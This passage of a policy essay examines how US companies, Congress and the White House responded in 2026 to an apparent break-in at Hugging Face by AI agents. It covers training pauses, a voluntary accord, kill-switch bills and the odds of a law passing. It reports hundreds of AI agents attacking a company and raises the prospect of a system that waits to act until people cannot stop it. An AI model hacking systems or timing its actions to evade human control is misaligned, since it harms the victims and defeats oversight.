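AI companies acted before governments did. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions immediately affected frontier development, unlike any government's response, but OpenAI could resume training whenever it judged its safeguards good enough.

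In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suspect that a slowdown may have more to do with how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money than with safety. They would rather officials use existing laws. Their suspicion is hard to test from outside, since a company could announce the same pause whether it was short of money or worried about its agents.

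Coordinated pauses also carry a legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, claiming that an agreed slowdown violated antitrust law. Whether or not the claim succeeds, it gives companies another reason to want a law that binds all of them, because obeying a statute is much safer than making an agreement with competitors.

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. The White House preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that asks each company for four things:

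- internal controls that monitor models and keep them from breaking into computers
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. The accord does not limit how powerful a model may be. It allows that the steps might become law "over time". Crowell & Moring compare it with the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. Over the next three years, the systems became far more capable, and Congress did not write those commitments into law.

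Foreign governments responded too. On 25 September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two countries had already held official talks on AI in 2024, but the incident channel went further. Twenty governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* the same month, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). Neither the dialogue nor the call imposes any obligations on companies.

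In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Accounts of the White House's 9 October statement on incidents differ. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026) says the administration now "requires" companies to disclose incidents immediately, while Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin writes that it "called on" them to do so. Both cite Axios. The second account seems more likely to be right, because neither mentions a law or penalty that would make disclosure compulsory.

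The US government can be firmer with AI companies. According to a Telegraph report that ASPI summarises, American officials ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in September to stop sharing models with the UK's AI Security Institute, then restored its access in October. If the anonymous sources are right, the order briefly reduced outside testing when more of it seemed necessary because of the incidents.

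| When in 2026 | Response | Binding or voluntary | New or already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stops part of its training for two weeks | Voluntary | New |
| 9 September | California laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors | Binding | Bills from 2025 |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary | New |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary | New, after talks in 2024 |
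| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary | New, but modelled on earlier practice |
| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Binding, but only for documents | Investigation already open |
| October | State lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety | Binding if the states win | New cases under existing law |
| 16 October | Ten federal practices for handling AI incidents | Voluntary | New |
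| By November | House Democrats ask five companies to report incidents within 48 hours | Voluntary | New |

The binding measures all rest on existing powers or on bills that legislators had begun before the summer. Florida went furthest by asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the court agreed, a state would have imposed a binding restriction on frontier development without new legislation. The November federal rule on renting advanced chips was binding and came quickly, but it was aimed at China and unrelated to the break-ins.

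### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

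The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so these results should not be read as a vote about runaway AI. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that people also oppose data centres because of noise and electricity bills. In its first vote after the election, on 9 November, the Senate also took up electricity prices rather than runaway AI, voting 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits and how data centres affect those prices.

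From January 2027 Democrats will choose which bills get a hearing and can summon executives. They will still need Republican votes to pass most laws, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60. To override a veto, they would need at least 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than they have. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this obstacle because he expects it to produce lighter rules. Some Democrats want safety standards, while others want AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported on 4 December that the party had not reached a consensus.

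The pending bills differ most in who could stop a model, and when. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an AI system had caused certain catastrophic incidents, which might be too late for the worst incidents.

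Anthropic has circulated its own draft legislation. According to Lau and colleagues, it would let the Commerce Department block a model only if the department persuaded a federal court that the model posed an immediate and predictable danger of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in losses. The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would change the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic is doing roughly what PJ Media described when it wrote of executives who want to shape the laws that follow a disaster, although no disaster prompted the draft.

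None of these powers would clearly have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, since it's hard to argue that 50 people were about to die. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, respond more directly to the summer's events. They would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the people responsible. That would help the next company hacked this way, but it might do little about a system that waits to act until people can't stop it.

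Sanders plans to reintroduce his superintelligence ban in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

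### Whether the harm was too small or the lag is not over

By 4 December 2026, nearly five months after the break-in, the United States had adopted no binding national restriction on frontier AI development in response to the summer's incidents, although they had drawn attention and many bills within weeks. Hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company, and industry leaders themselves had asked for a slowdown, yet the president responded with a voluntary accord. People who expect rules to come late can take this as confirmation and argue that the harm was too small. A politician could describe the break-in as a security lapse that the company had already fixed, much as Branwen said people would treat a warning shot. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* similarly forecasts that comprehensive legislation may not pass in the next two years unless there is a major AI incident.

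The other reading is that five months is too short a time to judge. Of the five American laws in the earlier comparison that followed a sudden disaster, three took longer than the 146 days between the start of the break-in and 4 December. Let *s* be the chance, judged in July, that the break-in would eventually lead to a binding federal law, and *r* the share of such laws that take longer than the time that has passed. If there is no law yet, the chance that one is still coming is

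*sr*/(*sr* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* at 50 percent and *r* at three-fifths, the chance is about 38 percent. Someone who thought the odds were even in July should therefore have become only somewhat more doubtful by December. Only one of the five laws took more than a year, so if Congress has passed nothing by July 2027, *r* falls to one-fifth and the chance to about 17 percent. Five laws are a small sample, and Congress may be slower now than it was in 1838. If nine-tenths of such laws now took longer than 146 days, the chance in December would be about 47 percent.

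A law passed in 2027 would not prove that the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face had caused it. The FRONTIER Act was before Congress a month before the break-in, and another, worse incident could happen before a vote. Even without the break-in, Democrats might have won and pursued AI bills because of electricity prices alone. But if Congress restricted frontier development next spring and nobody had died, that would be strong evidence against the claim that only a disaster can produce such a law, however much the break-in had contributed.
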